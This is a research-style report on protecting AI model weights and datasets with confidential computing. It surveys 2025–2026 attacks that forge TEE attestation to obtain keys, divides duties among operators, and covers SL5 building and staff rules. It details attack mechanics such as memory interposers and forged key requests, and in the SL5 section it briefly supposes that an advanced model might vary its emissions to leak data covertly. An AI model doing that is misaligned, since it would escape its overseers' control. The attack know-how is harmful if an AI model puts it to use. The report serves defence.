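NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a design for encrypting and attesting a whole training run, currently for on-premises machines with AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. FLARE is NVIDIA's software for federated learning. A project administrator builds a virtual machine image with the approved training code and sends it to each participant. When a participant starts it, the image attests the CPU, receives the key to its encrypted disk, and then attests the GPU before training begins. Nobody can log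 in, the firewall blocks all traffic not on an allowlist, and participants can't add their own code. The central server and the participants' machines check each other's evidence at the start and periodically during training.

The design addresses several ways the model could leak:

- The host's owner tampers with the software before the protections are active.
- An intruder gains access to a participant's machine, directly or over the network.
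- Someone intercepts the model on the network.
- Someone copies a checkpoint from storage.

NVIDIA FLARE's design mainly protects the model owner. How well it protects the data depends on where the machine is, because the volume that holds a participant's training data is unencrypted by design. This is acceptable for a hospital that trains in its own server room, since the hospital owns the host that can read the volume. If the company with the 20 GB dataset used the same design in a rented cluster, the cloud provider could read all 20 GB without breaking the TEE. FLARE leaves users to encrypt their data themselves if they need to.

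The host can also access two other volumes. One holds application logs, which remain readable after the virtual machine shuts down, so a training program that logs the examples it failed to process would expose them to the host. The other holds each site's settings, including its privacy policy, and the host can change them before launch. Being able to change them is useful to an owner running its own site but dangerous if someone else runs the host.

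Data owners also have to trust the person who builds the image and the machine used to build it, because the design assumes both are trustworthy. Only the project administrator may download the finished model. A data owner that can't accept these conditions should ask to inspect the code and reproduce the image before training on anything sensitive.

The method is also impractical for very large models. Each site would need at least six servers to train the example model, and each exchange would move 1 TB in each direction. Federated learning suits smaller models, or methods that train only a small set of additional parameters.

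### What accelerators still lack

Thiergart and colleagues compare current accelerators with what the SL5 draft would require and find three main gaps.

The first is dependence on the CPU. On Blackwell, the GPU's memory isolation and its checks on code rely on the CPU's TEE. The draft calls for accelerators that control access to their own memory and can deny the host access regardless of what software the host runs. Data would arrive encrypted from its source, and the accelerator would block the host's access before decrypting it. It would encrypt any results before restoring access. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that the CPU does not have to be trusted. For training, this would probably mean preparing and encrypting the batches in advance, because the CPU could no longer read the examples to assemble them.

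Physical attack is another gap, because data is unencrypted in the accelerator's memory and computing cores. Nertney and Mandakolathur say NVIDIA's confidential mode does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection around all of these parts, possibly including a mechanism that erases secrets when it detects an intrusion. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a related project, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth among their top priorities.

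The remaining gap is that operations that are harmless individually can leak data in combination. An accelerator must copy numbers, combine them and send out results, so a rule that approves each operation separately has to allow all three. An attacker who controls the order of the commands might therefore arrange approved operations so that protected data ends up in an output. A sound CPU TEE prevents the host from sending such commands, so the risk arises mainly if that TEE fails or if a future design no longer trusts the CPU.

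Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. The accelerator's firmware could accept operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC. Alternatively, the developer could merge many small operations into a few larger programs, called fused kernels, and verify that neither the programs nor their combinations leak anything. The second remedy needs no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write.

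Either remedy is easier to apply to a model server, which repeats the same operations for months, than to training or research code, which changes often. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether these methods are feasible for training and whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. They advise developers to approach chip makers while the next chips are still being designed, because new security hardware takes years to develop and can't be added to a finished chip.

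## How has attestation been broken, and what did that expose?

A KMS that releases keys after attestation depends on the hardware to record measurements correctly and to keep its signing key secret. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated both protections in laboratory tests on current servers. Some attacks required brief access to the machine, while others required only the software control that any cloud provider has. Separate research found that a client can verify a genuine machine and still send its data to a different one.

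### A board between processor and memory

An interposer is a small circuit board that sits between a processor and its memory modules and lets an attacker access the encrypted traffic. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built one for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and simple soldering irons. It works on DDR5, the type of memory in current servers.

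They exploited the fact that AES-XTS always encrypts the same data in the same place to the same bytes, a weakness that also affects encrypted disks. Someone watching the memory can't decrypt a value but can recognise it when it appears again. When a program signs something, the values it fetches from memory may depend on the bits of its secret key, so recognising those values reveals the key. Watching a single signing operation was enough to extract an Intel key.

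That key is specific to the processor and certifies its TDX attestation keys. Whoever holds it can sign TDX evidence with any measurements, on any computer, without a TEE. The machine was fully updated and had Intel's "UpToDate" status. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that a forged report with nonsensical measurements still verified as "UpToDate". A release policy would reject nonsensical measurements, but someone who had stolen the key would use approved measurements instead.

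The forged CPU evidence also defeated NVIDIA's GPU protection. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU report from another computer as their own and passed NVIDIA's checks while running workloads with no protection. They didn't have to break the GPU, because software in the attested virtual machine is supposed to link the CPU and GPU reports, and an attacker who can forge the CPU report doesn't need to run that software.

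AMD's newest servers were vulnerable too. Their ciphertext hiding option stops the hypervisor from reading a confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone from monitoring the wires. The team extracted signing keys from a program inside such a virtual machine.

Neither Intel nor AMD promised a fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected DDR5 platforms as the 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and the Xeon 6, and repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says AMD plans no mitigation for that reason. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that no microcode update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. These servers will therefore remain vulnerable until their owners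 replace them.

### Why old memory still decrypts

An attacker who can interfere with memory, and not just watch it, can exploit the fact that TDX and SEV-SNP keep memory secret but don't guarantee freshness. An old version of encrypted memory still decrypts, as an old encrypted file does, so the processor can't tell whether it is reading the latest value written to an address.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that drops selected memory writes. The processor continues as if the write had succeeded, later reads the old contents, and decrypts them without an error. This is dangerous when trusted firmware clears an area of memory before storing a security table there. If those writes are dropped, the table starts out with whatever the attacker left in that memory.

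On Intel TDX, the team used this to give a confidential virtual machine of their own access to memory that it should never reach. They demonstrated two consequences:

- They could switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. The host could then read the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original settings, so that later attestation looked normal.
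- They could overwrite the launch measurement of their own virtual machine with that of an approved one. The processor then signed a valid report containing the false measurement.

TDX has an optional, stronger mode called cryptographic integrity, which prevents the attack on the victim's memory but not the forged measurement. A model owner should still ask for it, because it protects the weights in a virtual machine that is already running.

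The parts for one interposer system cost $159, not counting labour and development. Unlike the TEE.fail equipment, it runs at the memory's full speed, so there is no slowdown to reveal it. An attacker who already controls the host's software needs one short visit to install it and can do everything else remotely. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal orders as ways to get that access. Guards at the data centre won't stop an interposer that is already inside a new server when it arrives.

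Manufacturers left freshness out to protect more memory. Chuang and colleagues describe server TEEs as a step back from Intel's SGX on personal computers, an older TEE that resisted replay but protected at most 512 MB. Server versions support up to 1 TB. An integrity tree could detect old data, but a tree covering 1 TB in 64-byte pieces has 34 levels, and each write would change a hash at every level. Wider trees have fewer levels but still slow down memory, which a processor uses far more often than a disk.

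Wilke's doctoral dissertation describes an attack that predates DDRop, in which brief access to the memory modules was enough to forge SEV-SNP reports. A missing freshness check can also be a risk without physical access. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes research in which a malicious hypervisor changes a system setting so that the chip's security processor may read outdated memory.

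### Attacks from the host's own software

Vendors can't dismiss software attacks in the same way, because confidential virtual machines exist mainly to keep out a hostile host. *Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, breaks this protection on AMD SEV-SNP. When an AMD server starts, its security processor fills in a table that records who owns each page of memory. Mior redirects those writes to a device the attacker controls. The start-up checks pass, but part of the real table stays empty, and the hypervisor can then change the protections that depend on it.

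The team used this to read and change a confidential virtual machine's memory, and succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's reports described the harmless software. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the software that starts the server, as well as a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A cloud provider can easily meet these requirements, since AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted and AI servers contain many suitable cards. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers tested only one chip, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. They think Zen 3 and Zen 4 may also be affected but had no setup to test them.

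*SKYFALL*, by a team at ETH Zurich and Google, describes an attack that reads data without forging anything. To save time, an AMD processor uses a short hash of an address to predict where in its cache a value is stored. Two addresses can have the same hash, and a hypervisor can use such a match to sample data it has no permission to read. The team recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test virtual machine. They had altered the machine to pause while the key was in the registers, but they say a real attacker could reach the same moment by running the victim a small step at a time. This directly threatens the weights, because the data key for the 1 TB file also passes through the processor's registers when the virtual machine decrypts the file.

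Both attacks became public in November 2026, after AMD had prepared fixes. The Hacker News gives this schedule:

| Attack | Fix from AMD, dated 12 August 2026 | Platform firmware for server makers |
|---|---|---|
| Mior | SEV firmware | Planned for December 2026 |
| Skyfall | Processor microcode | Planned for November 2026 |

Customers get the BIOS update from their server's manufacturer, which can take longer. A model owner who rents AMD machines should ask which version each server is running, because the provider may not have installed the fix.

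Patching one flaw of this kind doesn't stop attacks that use another. Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) had already forged SEV-SNP reports in *FABRICKED* by redirecting traffic inside the chip. AMD patched that flaw, but the patch doesn't stop Mior, which is unrelated. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* rates the earlier flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, which can mislead customers because the rating takes into account that the attacker needs administrative privileges. That requirement makes an attack less likely in an ordinary company, but in a rented cluster the administrator is the attacker whom the TEE is supposed to stop.

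Intel's processors have also leaked data to the host. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research in which a malicious host watches a virtual machine's cache use and timing to infer what it is processing. Intel says software inside the TEE can avoid the leak by following Intel's side-channel guidance. The developers of the approved training or serving program therefore have to keep its memory accesses from depending on secrets, and reviewers have to check this.

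Evidence from network equipment can be false too. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers flaws in the standard's sample code for TPMs, which some routers use for attestation. A privileged attacker could exploit these flaws to obtain a certificate for a false attestation key. AMD recommends updated firmware for its own platforms. A customer who relies on attested routers should ask whether the routers' makers used the same code.

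### The client checks one machine and reaches another

Many services use attested TLS, in which the client checks the remote software while setting up an encrypted connection. This works only if the machine that produced the attestation evidence is also the one that can decrypt the traffic.

Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of binding attestation evidence to a connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), which summarises a report in The Register. None of them prevented an attack in which the client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a malicious one. The affected products include Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. The disclosure includes CVE-2026-33697, a flaw rated high severity. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*,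 by Sardar, Aura and co-authors, formally analyses attested TLS, and *PRA-TLS* (2026) cites it as an ASIA CCS 2026 paper.

Attestation is vulnerable partly because an approved image produces the same measurement on any server, including one in an attacker's workshop. If the attacker has broken the TEE on that server and can redirect the client's connection to it, the check succeeds and the client sends its data to the attacker.

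Although all seven methods failed, being able to redirect traffic is probably not always enough to read it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) distinguishes weak designs, which bind only a nonce to the connection, from stronger ones, which bind the server's certificate. To defeat the stronger designs, an attacker also needs either the certificate's private key or the attestation key. *TEE Anchor* assumes that only a physical attack can expose these keys. Mior makes that assumption doubtful on an unpatched AMD server, where the host can read a virtual machine's memory, including any private key stored there.

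In the rented cluster, redirection threatens the dataset more than the weights. The KMS encrypts the weights' data key to a temporary key, so there is no long-lived certificate key for a thief to steal in advance. But if the second company uploads its 20 GB of plaintext examples over an attested TLS connection, it relies entirely on the connection's binding. It can avoid this by uploading the dataset as ciphertext and having a KMS release the key separately.

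The IETF's working group on attested TLS, SEAT, is building formal verification into its standards. This means proving mathematically that a protocol has the properties its designers intended. Another approach is to tie the evidence to secrets that exist only for the current connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) does this with TLSLatch, a system that works with existing programs and certificates. It was tested on confidential virtual machines from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. According to *TEE Anchor*, designs that check the evidence after the connection is set up should also prevent relaying. These changes don't help against an attacker who can forge the evidence.

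### What forged evidence does to key release

Suppose a thief has a copy of the encrypted weights and a signing key extracted from one Intel server using the TEE.fail method. The thief signs a forged attestation report with that key and sends it to the KMS to request the data key. The nonce is new, the certificates are valid, the firmware is up to date, debug mode appears to be off, and the measurements match the approved image. But the temporary public key in the report belongs to the thief's own computer. A correctly configured KMS encrypts the data key to that public key, and the thief can then decrypt all 1 TB of weights without touching a machine in the rented cluster.

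Something very similar has happened on the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose computers keep contracts private inside SGX. In an earlier attack on servers with older memory, researchers joined the test network with a forged attestation and received the secret seed its members share, according to the Ethereum forum post. Chuang and colleagues later obtained the network's master key by extracting one computer's private key directly from its memory. All of the network's validators share the master key, so breaking one computer exposed everything the key protected.

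The attacks differ in where they work and in what the key-release authority can do about them:

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Where it works | What the release policy can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | A key that signs any evidence | Any computer | Accept only listed chips; reject certificates once the manufacturer revokes them |
| DDRop | A false measurement in a validly signed report; other machines' memory | A server with the board installed | Accept only chips in guarded buildings |
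| Mior | A false measurement; the victim's memory | An AMD host with an altered BIOS | Require the fixed firmware |
| Skyfall | Keys and other data from registers | An AMD host that is running the victim | Require the fixed microcode |

TEE.fail makes it much more important to accept only listed chips, because a key extracted from one second-hand server works against every developer that accepts any genuine machine.

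Even with a list, large training runs give the thief many chips to choose from. If every server can request the key to the complete weights, the thief needs only one compromised server. Suppose a run uses 2,000 servers, each with a 0.1% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or 86%. Even at 0.01% per server, it is 18%.

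The model owner can limit the damage by splitting the weights. If eight servers hold one copy of the model, the owner can encrypt each server's 125 GB under a separate data key and give each server only its own key. A thief who breaks one listed server then gets an eighth of the weights. This doesn't work with training methods that send the full weights to every server. The dataset is harder to split, since 20 GB fits easily on every machine and engineers may want each server to read all of it.

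The KMS log may also reveal a forged request. If a key request uses the identity of a server that is still training normally, the KMS should refuse it and raise an alarm. One more key request would otherwise look routine, because a cluster of this size has nearly eight hardware failures a day.

### What the defences still achieve

The physical attacks hurt blockchain networks most because those networks often let anyone join with a machine in any location. A model owner who rents from a large cloud provider is less exposed, since outsiders can't easily reach the memory slots. The provider's technicians still can, which is a serious gap if the owner chose a TEE to avoid trusting the provider.

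Vendors sometimes release fixes for attacks they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that requires physical access and falls outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD still released firmware against it, including versions dated December 2025. The memory encryption problem is harder to fix because it is in the hardware.

When firmware can fix a flaw, attestation helps enforce the fix. AMD derives the report-signing key from a secret in the chip and the version of its security software, so a server running old software can't simply report a newer version. The report can also show whether a particular fix is active. For example, AMD lets a confidential virtual machine check that its host has the fix for a flaw that allowed administrators to load malicious microcode, and the KMS can refuse keys to any server without that fix. As demonstrated,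 Mior changes the measurement but not the software version, so a policy that requires the fixed firmware should still work against it.

This protection fails if the secret in the chip leaks. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only attack that extracts this secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Anyone who has the secret can derive the signing key for every version, including versions the server has never installed. Raising the minimum accepted version therefore won't exclude a compromised chip, and an owner of highly valuable weights may have to reject Milan processors altogether.

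The main remedy for physical attacks is to establish where a machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that TEE users have started to check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or to give secrets only to chips known to be in one. *TEE Anchor* proposes proof of which organisation holds the machine. Both approaches make TEE.fail and DDRop much harder to use, because the attacker has to get into a guarded building or tamper with equipment before it arrives. They also require someone to vouch for the building. If the provider does this, the model owner is again trusting the provider, though for the servers' physical security and not for all the software that runs on them.

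## Which duties stay with whoever runs the infrastructure?

A model owner can check a machine's software remotely, but the infrastructure operator has to stop strangers from opening the machine on site. The operator also does other work that attestation reports don't cover, such as destroying old disks and vetting new employees. Who the operator is depends on where the model runs.

### Who does what in three settings

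The developer in this table owns the weights. It can run its own cluster, rent one from a cloud provider, or install its model on a customer's machines.

| Duty | Developer's own cluster | Rented cloud | Customer's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical access | Developer, or the colocation firm that owns the building | Provider | Customer |
| Cabling and switches | Developer | Provider; the developer sets the rules for its virtual network | Customer |
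| Management controllers | Developer | Provider | Customer |
| Firmware updates | Developer | Provider installs them; the developer decides which versions may receive keys | Customer installs them; the developer decides which versions may receive keys |
| Availability | Developer | Provider runs the site; the developer arranges a second one | Customer |
| Backups | Developer | Developer | Developer for the weights; customer for its own data |
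| Disposal of media | Developer | Provider | Customer |
| Logging and response | Developer | Provider for buildings and hosts; developer for its programs and key requests | Customer for the site; developer for key requests |
| Staff vetting | Developer | Each for its own staff | Each for its own staff |
| Key-service administration | Developer, preferably a separate team | Developer; also the provider if the developer uses the provider's KMS | Developer, or a custodian it appoints |

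Some arrangements don't fit into a single column. For example, AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes servers that AWS builds on its own hardware design and offers for use in customers' own facilities. The customer then controls physical access to them.

A developer may overlook its share of the duties and assume that its cloud provider keeps remote backups of its checkpoints, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* points out that customers are responsible for these. This mattered in March 2026, when Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS groups its data centres into zones that can take over from each other, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, notes that AWS's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep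 out intruders and can't stop a missile.

The developer in the running example could limit its loss to about a day of training by sending one 6 TB checkpoint a day to a distant site. That takes a steady 560 Mbit/s, and a thief who took over the link could copy the 1 TB of weights in four hours. The developer therefore has to encrypt each checkpoint before it leaves. It also needs to keep a copy of the key outside the building, because the backup is useless if the only key is destroyed along with the building.

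The provider is responsible for disposing of old drives. AWS says storage media may not leave its data centres until staff have destroyed or wiped them using techniques from a NIST guideline. The developer can't observe this, but if it encrypted its files before uploading them, any of that data left on a discarded drive is ciphertext. The provider doesn't wipe the labelling contractors' laptops, so the owner of the 20 GB dataset has to arrange that separately.

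### How NVIDIA divides the trust

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out who does what when a company runs another company's model in a confidential virtual machine. These are the main parties:

| Party | Controls | Others rely on it for | Must not have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform operator | Hosts, firmware updates, network, storage, monitoring, incident response | Availability and correct launch | Plaintext weights, model keys or the contents of protected memory |
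| Data owner | Approved users, input and output paths, egress, logs and how long to keep them | Deciding which data may enter and what the service may log | Plaintext weights or model keys |
| Model provider | Weights, virtual machine image, key-release policy | Defining the approved program | Access to the data owner's infrastructure, stored data or operational logs |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier policy, KMS settings | Enforcing and auditing the policy | Control of hosts or virtual machines, by default |

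The operator can still switch off the machine, block its network or refuse to start it, and NVIDIA says confidential computing doesn't protect against this. If the operator starts the wrong image, attestation fails and the key management service withholds the key, so the mistake delays the model owner but doesn't expose the weights.

Responsibility for egress is less clear-cut, because the data owner decides which outbound traffic to allow but the operator runs the network that enforces the decision. If a technician leaves out a rule, everything may appear to work, and the data owner might never notice. Logs have the same problem. In the Kubernetes version of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, other parties rely on the operator to keep sensitive content out of its logs, and someone has to read the logs to check.

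The model provider doesn't see the operator's logs. If someone opens a server at the customer's site, the customer's alarm system may record it, but the provider sees only the requests that reach its key service. A contract could require the customer to report such events, but the provider would still be relying on the customer's honesty.

NVIDIA's threat model excludes leaky or malicious code in the image, side channels and physical attacks. Reviewers have to catch such code, and whoever runs the building has to prevent physical attacks. When a customer runs the model on its own premises, the customer guards the server but could also gain the most from opening it.

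### Buildings and equipment for SL5

The SL5 draft standard gives an idea of how much work the operator has to do against the strongest attackers. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on ICD 705, the American intelligence agencies' directive on rooms for highly sensitive secrets. All hardware in the SL5 Network, and every place where staff can access it, must be in a "Red Zone" that follows these rules:

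- Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken enclosure that also blocks sound. Builders may add windows only where safety codes require them, and those windows must not open.
- Every entrance has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors with sensors that detect anyone following an authorised person.
- Sensors cover every way in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if protected material is in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved containers.
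- Staff may not bring in wireless devices or use video-conferencing equipment.
- Cables carrying Weight Enclave traffic out of the zone run through hardened, alarmed conduit, even if the traffic is encrypted. The government's own rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

Computers also give off faint radio signals and draw varying amounts of power, and both can reveal what they are processing. Red Zones therefore need radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning. Thiergart and colleagues also call for separate shielding around racks that process protected weights, because a state could pick up the emissions and an advanced model might deliberately vary them to send messages out. They specify 100 decibels for the racks, which cuts a signal's power by a factor of ten billion, but haven't decided whether that much is needed.

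Under the draft, chip makers should protect accelerators from tampering during design and manufacturing, because someone who alters a chip in the factory can bypass every later defence. When the accelerators are delivered, the operator tests a sample to confirm that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation reports are valid and that the chips reject unsigned firmware. The operator also inspects critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, for example with X-rays and electrical tests. These inspections could find a memory interposer installed during delivery, which a valid attestation report would not reveal.

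### Staff, and the limits of private vetting

Thiergart and colleagues assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access (SenL-1) to custody of the weights (SenL-5). Every employee fills in a private version of the SF-86, the US government's background questionnaire. At the top two levels, vetters also interview the employee and their references. SenL-3 staff must report foreign contacts, SenL-4 staff must give notice of travel, and SenL-5 staff accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The employer repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

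Only SenL-5 staff may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Sensitive operations on the weights also need two people's approval, including at least one SenL-5 custodian. Following these rules takes a lot of staff time in a large cluster. With 16,000 GPUs and nearly eight hardware failures a day, hour-long repairs would occupy two people for most of a working day.

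The levels depend on access to models and critical infrastructure, so they don't suit every dataset. A contractor who reads all 20 GB of the training data but never accesses the weights could be assigned a low level and receive light vetting. The data owner should therefore set its own levels based on how much plaintext each person can read.

Thiergart and colleagues think this is as close as private companies can get to government clearances, and they doubt that it is enough. They say companies may need classified contracts, shared government information or new laws. They also ask whether a company's accreditation of its own buildings gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or site security manager certifies its Red Zones. The government's Trusted Foundry programme could supply some components, but only government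 contractors can use it.

State law is another obstacle. Most leading American AI developers are based in California, where an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, and the candidate can ask for a copy of the report. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites Senate testimony that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because employers don't want candidates to read a counterintelligence assessment. If the government did the checks, it could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation, but the company would then be relying on a judgement it couldn't inspect.

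The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence, energy and intelligence officials to develop partnerships with willing AI companies within 120 days, by early October. The partnerships may include help with vetting staff and with the physical security of data centres, but the memorandum doesn't require either, so a developer planning an SL5 site shouldn't count on this help until it has an agreement.

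### Audits, tests and contracts

Hardware attestation cannot prove that guards checked everyone at the door or that a technician wiped a drive, so a model owner needs other evidence for these duties, most commonly an independent audit. AWS says outside auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements over the year. The auditors may interview employees about media disposal, watch security camera feeds and examine door controls. They can also compare what they see with AWS's rules, such as the requirement that anyone who needs to enter a data centre apply for access to a particular layer of the building, with permission that expires.

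An audit covers only the sites, dates and records that the auditors sampled. A developer can learn little about the building that holds its 1 TB of weights from a certificate for the provider's data centres in general, so it should ask whether the auditors visited that building and when.

Auditors can also review a design. AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine Nitro, the hardware and software that runs its rented machines. Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, describes an architecture review focused on specific AWS security claims. Liguori, in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, lists seven claims that the review supported. They include claims that AWS employees have no way to log in to a host, that no administrative interface can access customers' content there, and that hosts run only tested and signed software.

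NCC Group found no gaps "as a matter of design". This is evidence that AWS didn't build in a route for its administrators, but it doesn't establish that every host in the fleet matches the design, or still does in 2026. AWS also both designs and operates the hardware, so a customer who accepts a Nitro attestation is still trusting AWS, whereas on a machine with Intel TDX the signing key comes from a different company.

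NCC Group did more hands-on testing for Google in 2025. Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, attacked a running system, reviewed source code and listed ways an attacker might get at customers' data. They found seven problems, all low-severity. For instance, the virtual machine included AppArmor, which restricts what each program may do, but had no rules for it to apply, so an attacker who got into one program would have faced fewer barriers.

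The review took 34 person-days, an amount of work that the 1,000-person operation SL5 is supposed to withstand could do in about a quarter of an hour. Intel TDX was out of scope, and researchers have since used physical attacks to forge TDX attestation evidence. The clean result is therefore good evidence about Google's software but provides little about the processor or physical security.

Operators can run narrower tests much more often. The NIST rules that Thiergart and colleagues build on require regular exfiltration tests, in which staff try to get data out. In the rented cluster, a tester could create a 1 TB file of random numbers and try to send it out through the approved storage account, the backup system and the management network. The tester should repeat this with a 20 GB file, because a rate limit that stops the larger file may let the smaller one through. If no data gets out,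 the operator has evidence about those three routes, but not about any the tester missed.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps. AWS includes its restrictions on operator access in its service terms, so a customer has a legal claim if AWS breaks them. But the customer first has to find out about the breach, and compensation can't undo a leak of model weights. A developer with enough bargaining power could ask for terms that help it detect problems earlier, such as notice whenever a technician opens one of its servers and a current list of chip identities. The company with the dataset should also require its labelling contractors to delete decrypted copies and allow inspections.

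### A hospital that tests its own isolation

University Hospital Bonn has published a detailed example of automated isolation tests. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) describes how the hospital set up DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, on one server with eight GPUs. The hospital was protecting its patients' records, not the model's weights, which anyone can download. It is both the operator and the data owner.

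The model and its chat program run in containers (isolated software packages) on an internal network with no route out. A gateway accepts requests only from the hospital's own network. To contact another hospital system, such as the one that checks staff logins, the service uses a separate relay that can reach only listed private addresses. Firewall rules on the host enforce these limits from outside the containers.

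The automated tests check that these protections work:

1. From inside the containers, they try to reach public internet addresses by ping and by HTTPS, and pass only if both fail.
2. They compare the host's firewall rules with the exact rules the hospital intended, including the address and port of every exception.
3. They check that the gateway refuses unlisted sources, that each container is connected only to the expected networks and that the host has no unexpected open ports.
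4. They confirm that the system shuts down the containers if forbidden outbound traffic becomes possible.

Comparing the exact firewall rules catches mistakes that the connection attempts can miss. If someone opened a route to a single outside address, the tests' attempts to reach other public addresses might still be blocked, but the comparison would show the extra rule. The connection attempts can also reveal a route that the firewall rules don't cover. Rerunning the tests after each software update shows whether the update has broken any of the protections.

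The system passed all its automated tests. During a one-week trial with 22 radiologists in July 2025, the monitoring detected no breach of the network boundaries. The trial is weaker evidence than the tests, since a week of ordinary use doesn't show what would happen during an attack. The hospital's information security officer also required a live audit before approving the service, which is now available to more than 10,000 employees.

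The shutdown limits how much can leak, and it protects large files better than small ones. If a similar monitor checked once a minute and someone opened a 1 Gbit/s route just after a check, up to 7.5 GB could leave before the shutdown. That is less than 1% of the 1 TB of weights in the running example, but more than a third of the 20 GB dataset. The shutdown also means that a harmless firewall mistake can take the service offline. A hospital can probably accept this for a text assistant, but in a training run, each false alarm could force thousands of GPUs to restart from the last checkpoint.

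These tests depend on an honest operator. An administrator who controls the host could disable the monitor or falsify its results, and tests run from containers don't reveal what the server's management controller can reach. In a rented cluster, the model owner could put the connection tests inside the approved virtual machine image, with a rule to erase the key if any test connection succeeds. Attestation would then show that the machine had started with the test program. The owner would still need the provider's help to test the management and backup networks.

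Isolation can also conflict with other duties. The hospital's works council, which represents employees, approved the service on condition that nobody collected usage statistics to monitor staff. The data protection officer limited chat storage to 30 days. Both conditions protect people, but they leave investigators with less evidence if an employee misuses the system and nobody notices for two months.

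### Does attestation replace trust in the operator?

NVIDIA says that checking evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust". Pey and colleagues similarly write that Google's system removes the need to trust Google implicitly, because it uses Intel's service to verify the machine and lets customers keep their data and keys at AWS.

This conclusion looks too strong given their own list of threats. Intel's service downloads its reference values and policies from a store in Google's cloud, and Google signs them. An insider who tampered with that store could make the service accept altered firmware. Pey and colleagues suggest requiring several people to approve any change, which would help, but customers would still have to trust Google to enforce that requirement.

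Pey and colleagues also describe a customer mistake that could expose data without any action by Google. Confidential Space has a debug version that allows remote login. If the customer's AWS access policy doesn't require the production version, a program running on the debug version can get access to the data. They found no existing control that prevents this, so whoever writes the policy has to get it right, even if the chip and the cloud provider both work as promised.

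With a working and fully patched TEE, an administrator who could otherwise read the weights from memory would have to find a new flaw, attack the hardware or get help from someone who controls the keys. Far fewer people can do this, and guarding the hardware and watching the key service is easier than monitoring every administrator. The opposing view, which can understate this gain for the owner, is that attestation moves trust to chip makers and key-release authorities while the operator remains indispensable. NVIDIA's own division of trust supports much of that view, because NVIDIA relies on the operator for availability and leaves physical attacks to others.

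In a developer's own cluster, the same company runs the hosts and the key service, so attestation protects against insiders only if different people run the two. In a rented cloud, attestation protects the weights from most of the provider's staff, and the provider's guards make physical attacks harder for outsiders. Attestation protects the dataset less if people also read it on ordinary workstations.

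A developer depends on attestation most when the hardware is on a customer's premises, because the developer controls neither the building nor the staff. The customer also has the best opportunity for a physical attack, since it can take as long as it wants and no outside guard will interrupt it. If losing the weights to that customer would be unacceptable, the developer should keep them off the customer's machines until the hardware can resist such attacks.
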